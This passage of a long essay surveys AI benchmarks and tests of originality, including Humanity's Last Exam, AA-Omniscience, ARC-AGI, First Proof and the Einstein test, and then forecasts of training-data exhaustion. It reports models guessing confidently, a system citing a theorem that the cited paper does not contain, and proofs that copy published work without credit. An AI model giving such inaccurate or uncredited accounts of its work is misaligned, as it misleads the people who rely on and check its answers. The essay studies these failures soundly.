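The Center for AI Safety, the company Scale AI and nearly 1,000 subject experts then built a harder test called Humanity's Last Exam. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), they tried each proposed question on several leading models and kept it only if the models failed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions, and expert reviewers cut these to 2,500. About 41% are mathematics. One of the others asks for a translation of a Palmyrene inscription on a Roman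 tombstone, and another asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports.

Early scores on *Humanity's Last Exam* ranged from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 8.5% for DeepSeek R1. They were low partly by design, since the test consists of questions that models of that time got wrong. GPT-5 later reached 25.3%. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 55.5%, according to Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs independent tests of AI models.

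It is hard to tell how much of this progress came from knowledge and how much from reasoning. A model can answer the hummingbird question only if it has read about the bone or can infer the answer from something closely related, but it may be able to solve a mathematics problem it has never seen. Artificial Analysis now also uses a refined set of 1,000 of the questions, split evenly between knowledge and reasoning, which should make the two easier to distinguish.

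"Humanity's Last Exam" states that a high score on its test would show expert-level performance on questions with definite answers, but would not by itself suggest AGI or an ability to do research. The same limit applies to any test of broad knowledge. Somebody has to know the answer to mark a question, so every question is about something people have already found out or could readily check. A system that had stopped at the edge of human knowledge and one that had gone far past it would both score close to 100%.

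When scores on a test of knowledge level off, the reason may be only that AI systems already answer nearly all of its questions correctly. MMLU scores have barely moved since 2024, while AI systems have gone from solving school competition problems to proving the Riemann hypothesis.

### Guessing

Most exams give no marks for "I don't know", so a student who is unsure should guess. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that models, and the companies training them, face the same incentive. The firm's test, AA-Omniscience, consists of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. It subtracts marks for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. When the test came out in November 2025, all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

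The test also measures what the firm calls the hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to answer correctly, including those it declined. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026. Yet only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly than GPT-6.2 Astra.

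Fable 5.2 seems to guess about as freely. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, it answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67. If the net score is right answers minus wrong ones, it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, more than half of the 21% it failed to get right. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of only 4%. LFM3-1.7B was close to the lowest, at 8%, though a model of that size can hold far fewer facts than the leading ones. Knowing a lot and recognising where one's knowledge ends are evidently separate abilities, and a test that counts only right answers measures just the first.

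The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it is a share of the questions a model doesn't get right, not of all questions. At a rate of 57%, a model that gets 79% of questions right gives wrong answers to about 12% of all questions, while one that gets 30% right gives wrong answers to about 40%.

Guessing is less of a problem for discovery when something checks the guesses. Claude's first 650 ideas about the Riemann hypothesis all failed, but this did no harm because Claude could find out that they had failed. A confident wrong answer about whether two drugs are safe together can do harm if nothing checks it. Leaked questions don't seem to have distorted these results much. Across 86 models, scores on the published questions differed from scores on the secret ones by an average of 0.2 points.

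### Easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. It has 544 questions in 136 groups, each with four versions of the same task. Each group started from a question that at least one leading model had got wrong, and was kept only if at least three of four people could solve that question.

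The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then asked how often a model would answer all four versions in a group correctly four times each, or 16 times in a row. The five models averaged 85.8%.

For the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, most of this drop comes from a small number of questions that it gets wrong nearly every time, even though it can usually solve other versions of the same task. It was right on 97.8% of single tries. If its mistakes were independent, it would get 16 in a row right with probability 0.978¹⁶, or about 70%, but the actual figure was 92.4%. Giving it four tries at each question raised its score by only a tenth of a point. Different models also often fail on the same version. In one group of four versions, 15 of the 18 models failed on one and made few mistakes on the other three, which suggests that this version was harder for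 models in a way people don't notice.

Almost three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures, which has little to do with knowledge. In another 8%, the model answered a familiar question instead of the one asked. It might give the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had been changed, or accept a false premise. In these cases, knowing the record made the model's answers worse, which is the sort of thing Wolf had in mind when he called the models obedient students. But such answers made up less than 1% of all the answers in the study. People also make this mistake. When asked about an event that had never happened, three of the four human testers named a real treaty.

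The human testers got 90.8% of the original questions right, so the best models were more accurate than the average person on questions chosen because people find them easy. People and models also had trouble with different things. In an earlier, larger set of questions, people did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models did badly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. Human and model accuracy were negatively correlated across 19 types of question (−0.64). People who assume that a model can do easy things because it can do hard ones, as they would with a person, will often be wrong.

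### Puzzles that need little knowledge

Along with his definition, Chollet published a test meant to require as little knowledge as possible. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules rely only on what he calls core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and can be counted. Each puzzle has a different rule, so memorising the answer to one doesn't solve the next.

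ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles of the same kind. ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and the score depends on how many actions this takes compared with the number people need.

The latest scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, published by the foundation that runs the tests, and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*:

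| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 95.8% | 93.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3, keeping only its own notes | 70.3% | 81.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3, also keeping its earlier reasoning | 100% | 97.7% |

Scores on the games rose extremely fast. In the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Part of the reason was that models had been forgetting what they had worked out, because the standard set-up lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 scored about three times as high when it could also keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. This seems a fair way to run the test, since people keep their memories during a game. But memory can't be the whole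 explanation, because GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with only its notes.

Chollet's definition gives most weight to how much experience a learner needs, and the number of actions a player takes in ARC-AGI-3's games is one measure of this. About 500 members of the public played the games to set a baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, when it could keep its reasoning, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines even after machines could win. Astra inferred the games' rules, wrote them down in a compact notation of its own, and used them to plan its moves.

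Astra compares less favorably with people on cost. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots cost per task beside each score because the foundation considers intelligence to mean solving problems with few resources. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for the whole test. People received about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses, so the same sum would have paid for nearly 1,500 human attempts.

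Cheap systems have improved quickly on the grid puzzles. The winner of the 2025 competition solved 24% of ARC-AGI-2 at $0.20 per task, according to ARC Prize. In 2026 the winner reached 91.25%, and four teams passed 85%, with systems that ran without internet access. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that ran a freely available language model on four modest graphics cards for 12 hours and scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. None of these costs include pretraining, just as the $12.78 excludes the player's schooling.

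Pretraining is also the main reason to doubt that the test excludes knowledge. *On the Measure of Intelligence* would add everything a model learned beforehand to the bottom of the fraction, and Astra had been trained on a large part of the human record before its first move. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) concluded that the reasoning of leading models still depended on what their training had covered. The Decoder complained that companies were tuning their systems to ARC's particular logic, and a model trained on thousands of similar puzzles has more than core knowledge to use on the next one.

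Systems that have read nothing can still solve some ARC puzzles. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network trained from scratch on the puzzles alone, in an hour and a half. It solved 44% of ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% of ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network that searches for short rules that explain the examples. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. A 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch has since reached 35.69%.

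So a system can solve a good share of these puzzles without the human record, and Chollet did remove most of the knowledge from them. But these small systems can do nothing else, so a moderate score is weak evidence of general intelligence. The leading models provide stronger evidence because they also prove theorems and write software. Measured by a test built to resist memorisation, they now learn unfamiliar rules at least as efficiently as people do, as long as the rules are fixed and there is a definite way to win.

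The foundation does not consider this result proof of AGI and is working on an ARC-AGI-4 that will require new ideas. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, agrees. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called the result impressive but suspected that the model would have plenty of trouble with open-ended work in the real world.

### Paid work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on such work, using 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields including architecture, animation and data analysis. The average project had taken a person about 29 hours. An agent succeeded on a project if human judges rated its work at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, in *Introducing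 Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Marcus was right that this would be harder than the games, since GPT-6 Astra scored only about 21%. But the best agent's score had risen more than sixteenfold in 13 months. How much of that rise could have come from new knowledge?

Knowledge that people produced during those months can explain almost none of the improvement. Freelancers had finished all the projects before the test began, so the knowledge they required was already available. The models could still have learned more of what people already knew. Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience, and scores on Humanity's Last Exam roughly doubled over a similar period, so broader knowledge probably helped somewhat.

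But missing facts don't seem to have been the main problem in 2025. Manus could search the web. Agents failed because they delivered files that wouldn't open, cut videos short, left out parts of the job or did amateurish work, and more knowledge would have prevented few of these failures. Knowledge also accounted for only one of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4. Most of the gain more likely came from training that rewards finished work, and from better software for letting a model use tools, check its results and keep track of a long job.

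The figures don't separate these causes, and companies may also have trained their agents on projects like those in the test. Researchers could separate the causes by giving the 2025 agents every document that a project called for and measuring how much their scores rose. If the agents still failed nearly everything, that would suggest they lacked practice in using knowledge more than the knowledge itself.

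## What tests of originality show

A breadth test has an answer key, so it can't give credit for an answer that nobody has thought of. Originality tests are much harder to build, because a system has to produce something that is not in its training data, and the result is scored on whether it is both new and good.

The examiner has to know that the answer is missing from the training data. Companies rarely publish the trillions of tokens they train on, and even if they did, a search for the exact words of an answer would miss a paraphrase or a translation. The examiner also has to judge the answer. This is easiest if somebody already knows it, but a widely known answer is probably in the training data. Judging an answer that nobody knows may take years, as it did with Galois's.

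Researchers have found three ways to avoid this problem. They can train a model only on texts from before a famous discovery and see if it makes the discovery again. They can test a model on problems that a few people have solved but not published. Or they can ask a model for new ideas and have experts rate them.

### Rediscovery

In February 2026 an interviewer at the Indian Institute of Science asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, what would convince him that a system was AGI. Hassabis suggested training a system on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing if it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. According to the transcript, IISc's *Fireside Chat* (2026), he said today's systems clearly couldn't do it and he thought success was still a few years away. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026), which reports the proposal from an AI summit in New Delhi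 that week, calls it the "Einstein Test".

A cutoff at the end of 1911 makes the test easier than it sounds. Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907, so the training data would already include the premise that Zahavy thinks a language model could not produce. The model would mostly have to do the later work, which he accepts a machine could plausibly do. A test of his claim would need a cutoff before 1907.

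Researchers have since drafted stricter rules for tests of this kind. A committee of experts would choose a breakthrough and assemble everything people knew before it. The system would learn only from this material. The testers would then give it a problem to work on, which for special relativity might be the strange behaviour of light. The system could ask for experiments, and the testers would supply any results that scientists of the time could have obtained. To pass, it would have to produce a theory equivalent to the historical one, or better.

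Giving the system a problem also gives away part of the answer. If physicists in 1905 had 1,000 puzzles they might have worked on, pointing to the right one gives the system as much information as about ten yes-or-no answers. The testers already know the solution, so they would find it hard to word the problem without hinting at it. AlphaEvolve's result on one problem improved greatly when its users told it only that a better one was possible.

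Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has tried a small version of the test. His model, Machina Mirabilis, has 3.3 billion parameters and learned from about 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text. Hla gave it descriptions of physical effects that led to quantum mechanics and relativity, and even Einstein's thought experiment about a lift. The results appear in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of a *Nature* feature.

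One of these effects was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Brighter light frees more electrons but doesn't make them faster, which is hard to explain if light is a continuous wave. In 1905 Einstein proposed that light comes in separate packets. Machina Mirabilis once generated an answer in which light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses, which is fairly close to Einstein's proposal. But it didn't develop the idea, and most of its answers were failures that sounded like 19th-century physics but didn't connect the facts.

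Even the near miss is hard to interpret. Newton had argued that light consists of particles, and people were still writing about his theory in the 19th century, so the model may have been repeating an old idea. Hla could also pick out the good sentence because he knew what Einstein had said. A physicist in 1900 reading the same answers would have had little reason to prefer that sentence.

Talkie is a larger model, with 13 billion adjustable numbers. It learned from 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases from before 1931. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford stopped there because American copyright has expired on works up to that date (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). Later text can get into the collection when a library records the wrong date for a document or a publisher adds a modern introduction to an old book. They built a filter to remove such text, but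 some got through. One version could name the president in 1936 and some of the laws he had signed, and the 13-billion version contains a little information about the United Nations and the division of Germany.

Even a little text from after the cutoff date could ruin an Einstein test. If one token in 100,000 came from later texts, a training set as large as Talkie's would contain 2.6 million such tokens, or about 20 books. One popular book on relativity would be enough to ruin the test for a model whose training data is supposed to end in 1911.

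It is also hard to prove that nothing has leaked. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes testing models with questions about 2,344 dated events. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff reveals a leak, but a wrong answer proves little, because a model may fail to recall an event that was in its training data. Levine's team instead measured how well Talkie could predict nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. Its predictions were worse for events after 1930, but the decline was clearest for those in the 1950s and 1960s. Text about the 1930s and 1940s may have leaked into its training data, or those decades may just have resembled earlier ones.

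Researchers can't avoid this work by telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1911. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that such instructions don't reliably keep later knowledge out of the answers.

The failures so far are very little evidence about larger models. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per adjustable number for each token. That gives about 4 × 10²⁰ calculations for Machina Mirabilis and 2 × 10²² for Talkie. The largest version of Llama 3, already more than two years old, has 405 billion adjustable numbers, and its training took about 1,800 times as much computing as Talkie's and more than 80,000 times as much as Machina Mirabilis's. Today's leading models have also had long training against verifiers.

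A model as weak as Machina Mirabilis probably couldn't follow a derivation of general relativity even if the derivation were in its training data. Its failure to invent the theory is therefore not evidence about originality in particular. A fairer experiment would compare two models of the same design and size, one trained on old text and the other on modern text. If the model trained on modern text could work through the theory and the other couldn't begin to, the difference would be evidence about originality. Levine and colleagues have already built a modern counterpart to Talkie, though they have used it only for ordinary tests.

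The team also asked Talkie to write Python programs, a task that nobody could have described to it in 1930. They showed it a few example programs and gave it 100 tries at each problem. All its correct answers were single lines or small changes to the examples. In one case, the example was a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and Talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. The team thinks this suggests that Talkie understands inverse functions. On Boden's scale, it is a very short step into a space that the examples had already opened. But models of this kind slowly improve at the task as they get larger, which is another reason not to conclude much from the small ones.

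There may not be enough old text to train much more capable models. Levine's team estimates that it could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. An earlier cutoff would leave less text. So the Einstein test, as Hassabis described it, may be unfair to machines until they can learn more from less text or make up for the shortage through self-play.

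### Disguised discoveries

Another approach is to use a strong modern model and disguise the discovery. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, rewrites landmark results as puzzles without the terms that would identify them. This avoids training a new model for every cutoff date, but it works only if the model can't recognize the original result in the puzzle.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested how much names matter, using an OpenAI model with 20 billion adjustable numbers. Each question gave two accounts of the same observations, and the model had to say which one reinterpreted them. For example, Hendrik Lorentz and Einstein had the same formula for how a body's mass grows with its speed, but Lorentz explained it by an invisible ether and Einstein by new ideas about space and time. The researchers made up two of the five cases.

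With the names left in, the model was right 87% of the time. When the researchers replaced every name with a meaningless label, it was right 48% of the time, no better than chance. Even then, it always got the relativity case right, because anyone who has studied physics would recognise 1/√(1 − v²). On the other four cases, it was right only about 35% of the time.

The model had evidently been reproducing known outcomes from its training data. That is discouraging, because choosing between two finished theories should be easier than inventing one. But the model was fairly small, and each condition had only 60 questions, with 12 repeats of each case. The relativity result is probably more useful, because it means that famous discoveries are hard to disguise when testing a model trained on accounts of them.

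### Laws of gravity

Researchers can also give a model only measurements, with no text. Keyon Vafa, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues did this with planets in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). Their experiment is close to the thought experiment in which an AI learns to predict the entries in Brahe's journal.

They trained a neural network on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems, and it became good at predicting where each planet would go next. They then trained it further to give the force on a planet, and used software to look for a formula that matched its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to

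m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The network's answers never fitted this law. They fitted a different wrong formula for each sample of solar systems, as if gravity changed from place to place.

So a model can predict very well without having found the law behind its data. A planet that orbits a star undisturbed keeps tracing the same ellipse, so a network that has learned to continue ellipses will make good predictions without representing force. Kepler could likewise describe the planets' orbits before Newton explained them. The training did not reward the network for finding one law that covered every solar system.

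The experiment is therefore good evidence that accurate prediction is not enough, but weaker evidence about a system asked to find a law. 张 reports that Mullainathan would judge an AI's theories by how simple they are, how much they explain and how well they predict. A network with a separate formula for every sample would do badly on the first two.

In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) think AI in physics has been moving away from theories. Ancient astronomers predicted eclipses from repeating cycles, Kepler later found formulas, and Newton and Einstein found principles from which formulas follow. AI has moved in the opposite direction, from early programs such as BACON, which looked for formulas, to the best-known recent systems, which predict the weather or the shapes of proteins without giving any. Shalyt's team attributes this to what people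 have chosen to reward rather than to any law of AI development.

They also sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, new equations and new mathematical frameworks. They give several examples of AI producing new solutions and new equations, but put a question mark where the AI examples of new frameworks would go. The human examples of frameworks include calculus and field theory. They wrote this in July 2026, before the autumn's largest mathematical results, but those results haven't produced a new framework for physics either.

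### Unpublished problems

First Proof, a project started by 11 mathematicians, uses small theorems that came up in mathematicians' own research and that they had proved but not published. Somebody therefore knows an answer to each problem, but it should not be in any training data, so the test needs neither old texts nor disguises.

The first ten First Proof problems came out on 5 February 2026, and anyone could try them for just over a week. Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, reports that the organisers wanted problems that needed some originality and not just a mixture of standard techniques. In the organisers' own trials, AI models produced confident proofs of all ten, but only two were correct, and a nearly identical proof of one of those already existed. For another problem, a sketch of the solution had been on a mathematician's website,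 and the models still couldn't fill in the gaps.

OpenAI spent the week working on the problems, using unreleased models and some feedback from human experts. It said that six of its ten solutions were probably correct, but mathematicians soon pointed out possible gaps in at least one. Nobody could tell how much the experts had contributed, and the organisers did not grade the entries. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, said that the correct AI solutions he had seen had "the flavor of 19th-century mathematics".

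The second round, in June, was much stricter. For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) asked mathematicians for problems that needed an unusual insight and had a proof of at most eight pages. The contributors could discuss the problems with an AI only if the company kept no record. They also wrote down in advance what was new about their own proofs. The organisers then tried the problems on several leading models and dropped two because an AI had found published results that nearly settled them. None of these models solved any of the ten remaining problems.

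The four systems tested were OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses, programs that call publicly available models many times and combine or check their answers. The organisers ran every system themselves, with no human help once it had started. About 30 mathematicians refereed the proofs as they would for a journal, without knowing which system had written each one. A proof passed if it needed at most minor revisions.

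| System | Main underlying model | Problems passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |

Between them, the systems passed seven of the ten problems. Technical faults disrupted Momus's run and caused ProofCouncil to fail one problem it would probably have solved otherwise. Each system had only one attempt, so a difference of one problem between systems means little.

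The referees' comments are more informative than the scores, because the referees also judged how new each proof was. ProofCouncil's best proof concerned an equation for a curve that fluctuates at random and gets a push wherever it touches zero. The three mathematicians who set the problem had needed four or five weeks to prove that such a curve cannot settle into more than one long-run pattern of behaviour. ProofCouncil proved this by a different route and got a somewhat stronger result on the way. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless and considered it novel.

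Another problem showed that a correct proof can contain little that is new. A short, wide strip of paper can't be twisted into a Möbius band. In 2025 Richard Schwartz published a proof that the strip's length must be more than √3 (about 1.73) times its width. For First Proof he asked instead about a surface made of triangles that can stretch, so that nobody could simply quote his theorem. He wrote in advance that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that didn't resemble his own.

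Three systems solved it, all by translating his published proof into the new setting. Some reused his point labels and invented terms, and ProofCouncil and UCLA's harness didn't cite his paper. Abouzaid and colleagues write that a human who had submitted such a solution would have been accused of plagiarism. But a different part of ProofCouncil's solution, a construction from six triangles, surprised and impressed the referees.

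A problem about coin tosses is especially relevant to the view that machines will go beyond the record by connecting things in it. Suppose that several coins each land heads with probability p and that each has a weight, with the weights adding up to one. For which values of p is the total weight of the heads always at least p with a probability of at least p? It fails for p = 0.4. With three equally weighted coins, the heads make up at least 40% of the weight only if two or more coins land heads, which has probability

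3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352

The contributors, Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, said their main new idea was noticing a link to an old conjecture about sums. If at least 4k numbers add up to zero or more, the conjecture gives a minimum for how many groups of k of them must also add up to zero or more. With eight numbers and groups of two, for example, the minimum is seven. The part of the conjecture that other mathematicians had already proved was enough to settle the coin problem for all p up to 10⁻⁴⁶.

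This is the sort of connection that Swanson looked for and that Patel expected from a system that had read everything. None of the four systems made it. ProofCouncil came closest, because its main tool was an instance of the conjecture in slightly different form, but it did not identify the tool as one. It proved the property for a family of values of p by an argument that the referees thought was new, so on this problem it was more original in its technique than in its use of the literature.

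The systems also cited their sources poorly. Referees found missing or wrong citations in most of the proofs that ProofCouncil and ChatGPT wrote. In the worst case, on a geometry problem that no system solved, ChatGPT cited a theorem that would have settled the problem at once, but the cited paper, an earlier one by the problem's author, contains no such theorem. Readers use citations to find out what is new in a proof, so a system that leaves them out will look more original than it is.

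These systems are already out of date. Within six months, Alpöge and Claude produced their Lean-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a far harder problem than any in First Proof. But the referees' findings still help interpret such results, because specialists could compare each AI proof in First Proof with a human one and with the papers behind it.

Once the organisers publish a problem, it can enter training data, so every round needs new problems. An unpublished problem may also closely resemble published work without its author knowing. One referee thought that an expert who knew certain recent papers could have solved the first problem in a few hours, although its authors had needed several days.

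### New research ideas

First Proof tests how a system answers a question somebody else has chosen. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University tested whether a language model could suggest what to work on. They had 49 researchers each write a proposal for a project on language models, and a program built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. Another model then edited all the proposals into the same style, and 79 researchers rated them without knowing who or what had written them.

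The reviewers rated novelty on a scale from 1 to 10, giving the AI's ideas an average of 5.64 and the researchers' ideas 4.84. The difference was larger than chance would easily explain. The AI's ideas seemed slightly less feasible, though the study was too small to be sure.

The experts may not have submitted their best ideas. Most came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it only a little above the middle of their past ideas. The reviewers also agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict. So the result did not show that the model was more original than a good researcher with time to think.

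A better way to judge an idea is to try it. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), by the same team, randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea from either an expert or the AI. The researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out their project and wrote a short paper about it. New reviewers then rated the papers, again without knowing where the ideas had come from.

Scores for the AI's ideas fell more than scores for the experts' ideas on every main measure, and the experts' ideas ended up ahead on several. Even the novelty scores of the AI's ideas fell further, although the people carrying them out had mostly kept to the original plan. The first reviewers must therefore have been rating something besides the idea itself, perhaps how striking the proposal sounded. A proposal may also be unusual because people who know the field can see that it won't work. The study covered only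 43 projects and used a model from 2024, so it doesn't show how today's systems would do, but it gives good reason to distrust ratings of ideas that nobody has tried.

### Sameness

The 2024 study also found that the model kept repeating itself. It generated 4,000 short ideas on each topic, but only about 200 were left after the researchers removed near-duplicates. Generating more ideas soon produced very few new ones.

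Different models also give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues collected about 26,000 real requests that have many good answers, then compared what language models wrote. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, most of the answers were that time is a river or a weaver. Companies train their models on much of the same text and often on output from each other's models, so using several models may add less variety than people expect.

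Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that 60% of answers are rivers, 30% are weavers and the other 10% are all different. The chance that two people get the same metaphor is

0.6² + 0.3² = 0.45

A reader who sees only one answer may still find it fresh. In a related 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, about 300 people wrote very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers thought the stories with AI ideas were more creative on average, but those stories were also more like each other.

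This is a serious problem for tests that rate one idea at a time. A reviewer who has never seen an idea will call it new, even if a thousand other people got the same suggestion. A fair test would also compare each idea with others that the same model and its competitors produce for the same request.

The evidence from mathematics is mixed on whether models also give similar answers to harder problems. In First Proof, the three systems built on GPT-5.5 Pro all translated Schwartz's argument. But on a problem that asked for a way to count certain algebraic quantities, they gave three different correct answers, none of which matched the human one. The difference is likely because Schwartz's paper provided an obvious route and the counting problem did not. If so, models are most alike when earlier work already supplies an answer. That would explain the river metaphors, since people have compared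 time to a river for at least 2,000 years.

### What each test counts as new

The tests' results differ partly because the tests use different meanings of "new". Rediscovery requires only that an idea be new to the machine. This is the weaker of Boden's two standards, though the ideas to be rediscovered include some of the greatest in history. First Proof requires an answer that isn't in print, but a system can reach it by an old method. The research-idea studies count an idea as new if it seems new to its readers.

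The same piece of work can therefore pass one test and fail another. The solutions to Schwartz's problem correctly answered an unpublished question, and the referees passed them but complained about how much the solutions had copied. Einstein's packets of light would have been a major success for Machina Mirabilis, but they would count for nothing in First Proof because every physics textbook has them. If Si's reviewers had read Einstein's paper in 1905, they might have rated it high for novelty and low for feasibility, since many physicists doubted the packets for nearly 20 years.

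Mullainathan's judgments of two AI systems show how much the choice of task matters. He helped to show that a network trained on orbits hadn't found the law of gravity. But according to 张, he regards an AI's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture as a real conceptual advance, because the system introduced some small new abstractions instead of just searching by brute force. He adds that it still drew on ideas in the mathematical literature and didn't make a leap like Einstein's. The two judgments are consistent because the network was small and learned only to predict positions, while the mathematical model was one of the strongest in existence and had a famous problem to solve.

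Differences in the strength of the models explain much of the remaining disagreement. The rediscovery experiments used models far weaker than the leading ones, and the idea studies used a model from 2024. First Proof used some of the best systems available to the public in mid-2026, and experts checked every line, so its findings deserve the most weight. It found that AI can produce arguments that specialists consider new, but that it often reuses published ones, and its answers don't reliably indicate which are which.

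None of these tests measures whether a system can find a good question or a useful definition on its own. The contributor of one First Proof problem said that the novelty was entirely in defining the object, and that he and his co-authors had found the answer within a few hours. All four systems found the answer too, but nobody had asked them to come up with the object. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding questions and definitions at least as important as proof, and say they have no concrete proposal for testing it.

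One slow way to test originality would be to have a model write 100 conjectures and definitions, then wait to see how many turn out to be useful to mathematicians. That might take ten years, and by then the model would be long out of date.

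## Would progress stop, slow or speed up past the record?

An AI that can go beyond the human record might still do so slowly. Lenat and Feigenbaum left open whether discovery would speed up or slow down past that point. The current argument is largely about data, because AI companies got an enormous amount of pretraining data almost for free, and whatever replaces it will cost more.

### When the text runs out

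The research group Epoch AI has made the best-known forecasts. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) expected developers to use up high-quality text before 2026 and lower-quality text between 2030 and 2050. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that people have published about 300 trillion usable tokens, and expected models to start training on all of them between 2026 and 2032.

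Two findings moved the date. In the 2022 forecast, books and scientific papers made up about half of all good text. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages can train a model better than collections of such works, which multiplied the estimated stock of text by five. A model can also be trained on the same text several times with little loss, which multiplied the estimate by another two to five.

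The true stock could be anywhere from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens, but this affects the date less than one might expect. According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, training sets have grown by a factor of 2.7 a year. Llama 3 used about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, so three years of growth at that rate gives

15 trillion × 2.7³ ≈ 295 trillion

A stock ten times as large would last only another 2.3 years. New writing can't keep up either, since the amount of data online was growing by about 7% a year in 2024, according to Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*

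Developers have some control over when the stock of training text runs out. Many train a small model on more text than is efficient, because small models are cheaper to run. In the extreme case, this would have used up the stock by 2025. Developers can also train a larger model on the same text. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this could bring gains equivalent to using up to 100 times as much computing before they level off.

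*AI in 2030* (September 2025) still projects that public text could run out before 2030, but not data as a whole. Images, video and sound might increase the stock tenfold, though nobody knows how much a model learns from an hour of video compared with a book. Models also produce text themselves. In early 2024, OpenAI's models were generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year, more than twice Llama 3's training set. Because of model collapse, most of that text would be useless for going past the record unless something picked out the good parts.

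Companies now depend heavily on practice. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek R1's reasoning training began with tens of millions of tokens of human data with checkable answers and generated trillions of tokens of attempts. Much of this practice happens in reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring. Barber and Denain call these environments central to how the leading companies train models, and cite a 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in a year.

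This source could run short too. *A Stargate for Data*, by willdepue, warns that companies are quickly running out of tasks hard enough to be useful. It estimates that they pay outside data suppliers about $7 billion a year, and predicts that spending on data will pass $100 billion a year by 2030.

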